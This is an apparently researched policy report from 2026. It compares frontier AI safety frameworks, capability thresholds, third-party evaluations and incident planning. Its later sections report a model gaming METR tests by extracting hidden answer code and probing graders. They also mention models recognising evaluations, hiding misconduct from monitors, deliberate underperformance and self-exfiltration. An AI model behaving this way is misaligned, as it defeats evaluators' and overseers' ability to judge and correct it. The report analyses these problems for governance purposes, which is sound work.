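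The two agendas conflict over open models. The New Delhi endorsers favoured open-source applications and the wide diffusion of AI, while the scientists near Oxford wanted compulsory registration of powerful models, including open-source copies. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer withdraw it, so the "immediate termination" of every copy is practically impossible. Whether that matters depends on the marginal risk of open models. To judge that risk, governments need evidence as well as a statement of priorities.

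## How companies' own risk assessments compare

Much of governments' evidence about dangerous models comes from the companies that build them. Each developer decides which dangers to test for, how bad a result must be before it acts, and whether its safeguards are good enough. Developers use similar terms for their verdicts, such as "High" and "Critical", but don't always mean the same thing by them.

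### How a developer reaches a verdict

Most developers follow roughly the same steps. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework, they are:

1. Staff write a *threat model*, which describes how someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe, or how the model could cause one by itself.
2. They test whether the model has the abilities that the threat model requires.
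3. They compare the results with a capability threshold.
4. They judge how much risk remains once safeguards are in place.
5. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the assessment and decide whether to go ahead.
6. The company publishes a redacted version, in a Risk Report every three to six months.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose.

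At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documents before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues, but calls full safety cases an aspiration.

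Much of this work relies on judgement rather than measurement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight main claims to argue that the company's models will not cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Another is that Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to contain the harm if such misalignment exists. If one reader takes these phrases to mean 1% and 60%, and another takes them to mean 10% and 55%, the first will put the chance of an uncontained problem at 0.4% and the second at 4.5%, although both accept the two claims. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the argument.

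### Six frameworks

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). These include Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote its framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. The table gives each version's date because developers revise these documents often.

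| Developer | Risks with thresholds | Threshold | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI; automated research | Separate description for each risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Stronger safeguards; a delay only in limited cases |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | High: amplifies existing routes to severe harm. Critical: opens new ones | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
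| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated research; misaligned AI | "Critical Capability Levels" for each risk | Internal governance bodies | Review of a safety case before release |
| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | High: significant help towards a catastrophe. Critical: uniquely makes one possible | Senior leadership | High: no release. Critical: development stops. Both apply until the risk falls |
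| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | For example, the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Company staff named as risk owners | Release depends on meeting the target |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; loss of control | Yellow line: early warning. Red line: intolerable | The developer applying it | Yellow: controlled release. Red: suspension |

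Companies can respond differently to the same risk rating. At Meta, "Critical" means stopping development until the risk falls. OpenAI gave its model GPT-6 Cyber a "Critical" rating and released it to a small group of vetted customers on the same day, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Restricting access to people who repair software may be a sensible safeguard, but a legislator who knew only Meta's definition would misunderstand what OpenAI's rating meant.

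OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds depend on what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards, while xAI's example threshold measures how often the safeguards work. A highly dangerous model that nearly always refuses harmful requests would meet xAI's target but cross the other companies' thresholds.

The companies also cover different risks. OpenAI judged that its model Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, but Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks and so has no equivalent finding. Google DeepMind sets a threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's framework covers only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that this limits it to specific dangers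 that somebody has already named and knows how to measure. The objection is strongest for loss of control, because researchers disagree about how it would happen, although a threshold for dangers nobody can describe would be impossible to test.

Companies do not share a definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines it as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats as an example, and addresses the lower threshold in California's SB 53 in a separate document. A company can therefore use one definition of catastrophe for its own decisions and another for the regulator.

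### Biological weapons

The two companies' levels are easiest to compare in biology, where both distinguish known weapons from new ones.

| Level | Who gets help | What they could make |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Someone with basic relevant training | A known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Someone with a basic technical background | A known type of weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
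| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | A novel weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work through laboratory equipment | A highly dangerous novel threat, or in the automated case a known regulated one |

OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 are close enough that a model at one level would probably be at the other. The baselines differ slightly. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with what people could get from the tools of 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic compares it with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. The choice of baseline matters more every year, because a new model can be only slightly more helpful than last year's model and still be far more helpful than a search engine.

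Anthropic's CB-2 threshold and OpenAI's Critical threshold are harder to match. Anthropic asks whether a model could replace, from design to dissemination, one of the few hundred leading specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI asks whether a model could "enable" an expert to develop a novel threat. A model that greatly speeds up an expert's work without replacing any specialist might meet OpenAI's test but would not meet Anthropic's.

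Anthropic's Mythos 5 may be such a model. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached CB-2. Both statements can be true, because a model can help significantly without being able to replace a specialist.

They would have been harder to reconcile four months earlier. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), from February, a model reached the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic changed this wording on 26 May, two weeks before it published the system card, saying the new version better matched the threat it was worried about. The change raised the ability required to reach the threshold but lowered the harm required. The February threshold applied only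 to weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the May version covers weapons that could do comparable damage. The public cannot tell from the two definitions alone whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold.

### Automated AI research

Both companies also watch for the point at which AI speeds up AI research so much that people can no longer keep up, but they measure it differently.

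A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

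Anthropic would reach its threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also reach the threshold if it observed or expected AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seemed likely to lead to further acceleration. The earlier rate has to be both the fastest that Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models without much help from AI and the rate it would otherwise have expected.

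"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years in one make an 81-fold gain. If OpenAI measured progress in the same way, its fivefold pace would mean a gain of about 59,000-fold in a year.

A company's rate of progress can stay flat even if its researchers become twice as productive. For example, if progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, and the tools exactly make up the loss, AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but progress has not accelerated. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its policy to clarify that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because the company would expect the trend to continue rather than speed up.

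METR studied Anthropic's data for 11 weeks. Benchmark scores for the company's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Employees told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, although this figure comes from interviews and informal polls.

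On these numbers, one company could get three different verdicts:

- Its models would probably be at OpenAI's High level, if the employees' claims are even roughly right.
- It would be about at Anthropic's own threshold, since the confidence interval includes rates above and below two.
- It would be well short of OpenAI's test of a fivefold pace.

Anthropic's statements in November show how much the verdict also depends on what the company is assessing. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it wrote that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, the company told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold, based on future models and its overall progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the first document is about a single model and the second is about the company's expected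 research, so both can be true, although investors and users received what looked like opposite answers.

Outside reviewers had already raised this possibility in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. Some at METR therefore doubted how Anthropic had classified a risk that both organizations considered low.

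The public can't check either view properly. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The risk of speeding up other developers is a reasonable safety argument for hiding the evidence from competitors, but it doesn't justify hiding it from a regulator bound to secrecy.

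### Can the verdicts go on one scale?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds can be roughly ranked from lowest to highest for some risks. In biology, OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 come first, followed by Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical. For automated research, the order is probably OpenAI's High, Anthropic's threshold, then OpenAI's Critical. The thresholds can't be ranked for cyberattacks, because Anthropic has none, or for misaligned AI, because OpenAI treats related abilities, such as deliberately underperforming in tests, as subjects for research and sets no High or Critical levels for them.

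A label also doesn't show how strong the evidence was. On 7 August, based on tests and expert opinion, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). On 1 September, after further tests, it said the model had them (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). If another company announced "Critical" when it could not rule out such capabilities, and OpenAI waited until it had concluded that its model had them, the more cautious company would appear to have the more dangerous model.

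OpenAI has called for international standards with shared definitions of good evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It has since proposed a common measure of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company would base limits mainly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about what comes next is, on average, the same as in a choice among 10 equally likely options.

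Anyone can calculate perplexity without agreeing on what is dangerous. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from letting a model reason in steps. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Even a perfect version would measure only general ability, so two models could predict text equally well when only one had learned advanced virology. A regulator could use a shared measure to decide which models to examine, but would still need someone to examine them.

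### What outside raters make of the companies

In a 2025 review, METR compared 12 companies' policies without scoring them. It found several common elements, including capability thresholds, protection against theft of the model's weights, limits on misuse after release, and conditions for halting deployment. This overlap is useful to legislators because it suggests what they can ask of every developer, but the companies may still disagree on what each element should contain.

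Two nonprofits do give scores. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in frontier development, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a French organisation that works on risk management, rates how well each company identifies, analyses and controls risks. Both published results in July 2025:

| Company | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
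|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

The raters agreed that Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead and that no company was doing well. They disagreed about Google DeepMind, which the Future of Life Institute placed well above Meta and SaferAI placed slightly below it. The institute also graded companies on other criteria, including the harm their present models cause and how openly they share information, so a company with a weak risk policy could raise its score in other areas.

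Google DeepMind objected at the time that the reports did not take all its safety work into account. Any rating based largely on what companies choose to publish will probably miss some of their work. A more basic problem is that a high score for a written policy shows only that the policy is good, not that the company will keep to it. Anthropic had the best score from both organisations in July 2025 but withdrew the central promise in its policy seven months later.

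### What happens when safeguards fail

Better and more comparable assessments would still mainly help prevent a disaster. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers have put nearly all their effort into prevention and have not worked out with others what to do if it fails. Even if 10 developers each had only an independent 1% chance of a serious failure every year, the chance of at least one within five years would be about 40%.

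One example is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself. It is not clear how dangerous such a model would be or who should respond. The developer, the cloud company whose machines it runs on, and the government might first discuss these questions during the emergency.

Mengesha thinks markets will not fix this. Everyone benefits if society can absorb a shock, but the costs fall on the company that slows down or keeps staff in reserve. Vague plans also leave a company more room to negotiate with regulators and rivals. He therefore proposes a Scenario Response Registry:

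1. An independent panel writes scenarios of possible failures.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and conflicts, and suggests changes.
4. The participants practise, and the panel updates the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

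Other fields already have parts of such a system. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. Nuclear authorities share a scale for classifying accidents, so they don't have to argue about terms when an accident happens.

Like other if-then rules, these plans don't require the participants to agree on how likely a disaster is. A company that thinks an escape is almost impossible can still write down what it would do if one happened.

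Mengesha admits that companies might file detailed plans they have no intention or ability to carry out, and that a complete set of plans could give everyone false confidence. He suggests that participants post a bond that they lose if they fail to act when their own trigger occurs. Someone would have to decide whether the trigger had occurred, so the registry would need a forum with its own powers.

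He also cites experiments in which players had to pool money to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was. A registry would show participants each other's plans but not where the danger starts, so it might not restore as much cooperation as he hopes.

Mengesha assumes that frontier safety policies contain firm commitments to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. By the time the paper appeared in 2026, Anthropic had dropped its version of that commitment.

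### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated the measures it would take in any case from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

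Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, but only in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It may also choose to pause at other times.

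Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one company cannot control the total risk. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Two weeks before the change, it wrote that ruling out that a model had reached the earlier threshold for AI research now took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

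GovAI gives the change qualified support, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't keep. It adds that the result will depend on how Anthropic applies the policy and how its competitors react.

One critic, thezvi, replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had already relied on the promise when making important decisions, and that the new policy is built around flexibility. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, listed the lost commitment among reasons to doubt the company. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered by listing sacrifices the company had made, such as supporting SB 53 and delaying the release of Mythos. Those choices are evidence that the company takes the risks seriously, but they don't replace the promise, because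 Anthropic could have decided each of them differently without breaking its word.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is plausible, but the conditions it chose could prevent a pause that everybody wants. If two companies would each stop only with strong evidence that the other was being equally careful, and neither can check, both will continue. OpenAI describes almost this situation, saying that it paused training without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, although this hurt its competitive position. Anthropic writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

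Both companies slowed down on their own in 2026. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of new ones by six weeks. So a developer can stop alone for a few weeks. It is much harder to say whether it could stop for a year, and the old promise had no time limit.

When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold for automated research, its policy did not automatically require a pause under the new conditions. The policy would have required one only if Anthropic had clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its competitors were safe, and it is hard to see how it could have had either.

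Anthropic has also changed smaller parts of the policy shortly before applying them. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late, then extended the permitted interval from three months to six. It revised the CB-2 threshold two weeks before the Mythos 5 system card. It revised the threshold for automated research on 8 July 2026, and its next Risk Report covered the models it had on 15 July. One innocent explanation is that people discover bad wording when they try to use it. Anthropic publishes its changes with reasons, and some have made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review.

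OpenAI is in a similar position. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 analysis, noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after Astra came close to that level. OpenAI was therefore deciding what "Critical" required while it had a commercially valuable model waiting for release.

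In Bovens's terms, a forum can't hold a company to a standard that the company may change before the forum asks about it. A regulator could require developers to report each verdict twice, once under the current wording and once under the wording in force when training began. For Mythos 5, the public would then have known whether the new definition of CB-2 changed the verdict. Freezing the policies would be a poor remedy, because some of the old thresholds were badly drafted.

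## Whether common tests can settle the matter

Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and 20% may never agree on a forecast, but they could both watch a model attempt a task and agree on whether it succeeded. Shared tests might also make developers' verdicts comparable and supply the warning signs that if-then rules depend on.

### What the testing institutes have agreed

Governments have set up a network to develop such tests. Its members are the institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the United States and the EU. China does not belong. The members set out six qualities of a good assessment in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024):

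- *Actionable*: the results feed into decisions about safeguards, for example through a level of tolerable risk that someone has set in advance.
- *Transparent*: evaluators disclose their methods and results as far as safety, privacy and commercial secrecy allow.
- *Comprehensive*: they use several methods, connect what they measure to real harms, and make claims that evidence could refute.
- *Multistakeholder*: specialists in the risk and people it could affect take part, as well as engineers.
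- *Iterative*: evaluators repeat the work at regular intervals, before and after release.
- *Reproducible*: they document it well enough for outsiders to repeat it.

The members hoped to build a "shared scientific basis" on these points, but each remained free to adapt its assessments and weigh risks against benefits in its own way. They said tolerance levels could be useful but set none. Two institutes could therefore follow all six points, get identical results for a model, and still disagree about whether it was safe to release.

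The institutes ran a first joint test before they launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024, according to a fact sheet on the launch from NIST, the American standards agency. In the network's *Mission Statement*, members said their testing work might include more joint exercises.

In December 2025 the group took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety". The United States remained a member even as it opposed the UN's scientific panel, which suggests that governments can agree on measurement more easily than on a description of the dangers. But American officials do not treat measurement as neutral. NIST (2026) says its AI centre will "advocate for U.S.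 interests" in the network.

According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), members at that meeting agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, report each test separately, state their uncertainty and check their results, for instance by reading transcripts of what the model did. Members could not agree on whether evaluators should use *risk models*, which are theories of how what they measure could lead to real-world harm. Without such a theory, it is hard to tell from a test score how dangerous a model is, so the members have not settled the question that matters most to the wider dispute.

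### Three answers for one model

Even a score can be hard to agree on. METR, the organisation whose conclusions were the best crux in the adversarial collaboration, summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*. It gives the model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. It then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

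where *P* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, and says nothing about how long the model can work unattended.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests that would grade it. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

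| How METR counts the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizons of leading models released since 2023 were doubling every 131 days. At that rate, a 24-fold rise takes about 20 months, so the scoring rule alone could shift this model's result by the equivalent of more than a year and a half of progress.

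Each rule can be defended. A customer who wants working code has good reason to count cheating as failure. A security official may think that a model able to break into its own exam has shown a relevant skill, but stealing an answer does not show that the model could do the 270 hours of work that the answer represents. Leaving the cheating out is less neutral than it sounds, because it removed all the data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

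METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based that conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Those are reasonable grounds, but a reader who distrusts OpenAI's figures has no robust measurement from METR to use instead.

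### A laboratory trial with two readings

Hong and colleagues' biology trial had no comparable scoring problem. Staff who did not know which participants had used AI judged the samples against criteria set before anyone knew each group's results. The core steps of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production were completed by 5.2% of the participants with language models and 6.6% of the others. Nobody disputes these figures, but each camp can still use them to support its position.

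People who think the danger is exaggerated can point out that the models were expected to do well here. The developers' safety filters were off, and participants had all the equipment and materials they needed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which the median forecaster had expected AI to raise the completion rate from 12% to 27%. Participants with AI also lost confidence in it over the weeks, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

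Those who are more worried can respond by pointing to the study's details. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Two in five people in the AI group never showed the model a photograph of their work, so more practised users might have done better, and newer models might also improve the results.

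The sample was too small to exclude either view. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but they saw so few successes that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Their pooled estimate is a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A sceptic can correctly say that this probably rules out large effects as of mid-2025, and someone who is worried can correctly say that the same analysis gives an 85.5% chance that the models helped. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, takes a position between them in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, saying that a large effect is unlikely but that only a bigger sample could show the precise effect.

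### The same models, tested by governments and developers

Hacking tests give the clearest chance to check a developer's claims. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software weaknesses. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges, which no model could do before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

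This broadly supports Anthropic's account of exploitation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is more doubtful about the model's ability to find weaknesses. Companies with access to the model reported far more serious flaws than usual, but they were also spending heavily on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, got one report of a minor flaw and four false alarms from the model.

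Some people argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so Anthropic must have exaggerated. Epoch AI found two mundane reasons for the disagreement. Some comparisons used the weaker of the two versions of Mythos Preview, and several of the tests were too easy for both models to show a difference.

Scoring rules differ here as well. AISI reports a model's average result per attempt on its challenges and ranges, while OpenAI passes a model on one of its own simulated networks if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten would score 10% under AISI's method and have an 81% chance of passing under OpenAI's. OpenAI's method suits cases where an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and AISI's suits networks where one failed attempt alerts the defenders.

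AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Quinn, a journalist, took this as a sign that it was still unclear whether Anthropic's warnings were justified. Someone who runs a small hospital's computers could find the same result alarming.

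### From a score to a long-term risk

Getting from any of these results to a risk over decades takes several steps, each requiring a judgement that the test does not supply.

| Step | Example | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| From a score to an ability | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Whether cheating counts, and whether the evaluators saw the model's best work |
| From an ability in a test to an ability to do harm | "The Last Ones" | How much real defences, missing materials or lack of skill would hold an attacker back |
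| From an ability to do harm to its likelihood | The biology trial | How many people would try, and how often others would stop them |
| From present likelihood to a risk over decades | Trends in hacking ability | Whether progress continues, and how well society adapts |

Tests differ greatly from real work even where nobody intends harm. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. An eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new hire than by an experienced employee, and models do worse on messier tasks. Real crimes are also messy, but the biology trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants did the steps as separate exercises rather than as one project.

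Parry and colleagues studied how people turn trial results into estimates of likelihood. They asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After the 65 who answered again had learned the trial's results, their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of those without it, their median rose to 0.7%. They therefore expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to only about double the danger. The smaller increase in danger makes some sense because the question included accidental laboratory leaks, and those from professional laboratories do not depend on what novices can do.

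The forecasts also moved closer together, which is some of the best evidence that a common test can narrow a dispute about risk. The respondents had disagreed about something the trial could settle, which was how many novices would succeed without AI. The median virologist had expected 30% to succeed, and the median superforecaster 8%. However, Parry and colleagues also showed respondents each other's forecasts, so the trial may explain only part of the convergence.

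A test does much less to settle a disagreement about something it does not measure. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance that novices cause a biological catastrophe without AI at 0.1%, and another puts it at 0.001%. Both accept evidence that AI multiplies that chance by 1.4. Their estimates become 0.14% and 0.0014% a year, or about 4% and 0.04% over 30 years if nothing else changes. They are still a hundredfold apart because they disagree about how many people would try and what would stop them.

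The assumption that nothing else changes is also the least believable part of the calculation. AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI then found that two new models had substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Over two years, the earlier rate implies an eightfold increase and the later one about a 34-fold increase. Three months of new data changed a two-year projection by a factor of about four, so a 30-year projection would be little more than a guess.

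### Tests that wear out

A test is most reassuring while models still fail it. If a model can't do the simple version of a dangerous task, it probably can't do the real one. Once models pass, the test can no longer rule out the danger, and it doesn't show how large the danger is.

Models now reach that point quickly. By February 2026 METR (2026) was describing its newly expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated", and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's range "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an industrial system. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May a newer version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. That version also finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, that rise could easily be chance,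 so even a headline result from a new test should be interpreted cautiously.

Changing the test makes it harder to compare models over time. When METR moved to its present set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

Thorough studies are harder for new models to overtake, but they take longer. The biology trial occupied four people for more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while the participants were in the laboratory. One of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026), proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still informative. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the cost of one leading set of biology questions, so he sees skilled staff as scarcer than money.

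He limits the proposal to releases that a developer can largely reverse, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model that runs on the developer's own servers. He also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to make.

### Who lets the evaluators in

Outside evaluators mostly see what developers show them. For METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

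METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". In Bovens's terms, an evaluator working under these conditions can inform a forum but can't be one, because the company it examines could block some of its conclusions.

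The biology trial shows a better way to handle dependence on industry, though not a perfect one. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, paid for part of the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Staff from several developers also helped with design and operations. But the researchers registered their main question before the trial began and their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI. After the laboratory work ended, they lowered the threshold for success in virus production because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. They still didn't know which group would benefit, so they could not have chosen the change to favour either one. A developer that changes a capability threshold when it already has test results for its new model offers no such assurance.

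If a model can recognise tests, evaluators need more than access to the finished model. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was in, and a model that does this may behave differently elsewhere. Researchers have also found that some models try to hide misconduct from the people who monitor them. METR therefore found the model's open cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed such behaviour and reported it, and said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less. This argument is sensible, but it makes a fall in cheating hard to interpret, since it could mean that developers have fixed the problem or that models have learned to conceal it. METR thinks evaluators could distinguish between these explanations only with deep access to a company's internal systems, which is the main argument for placing them inside the companies.

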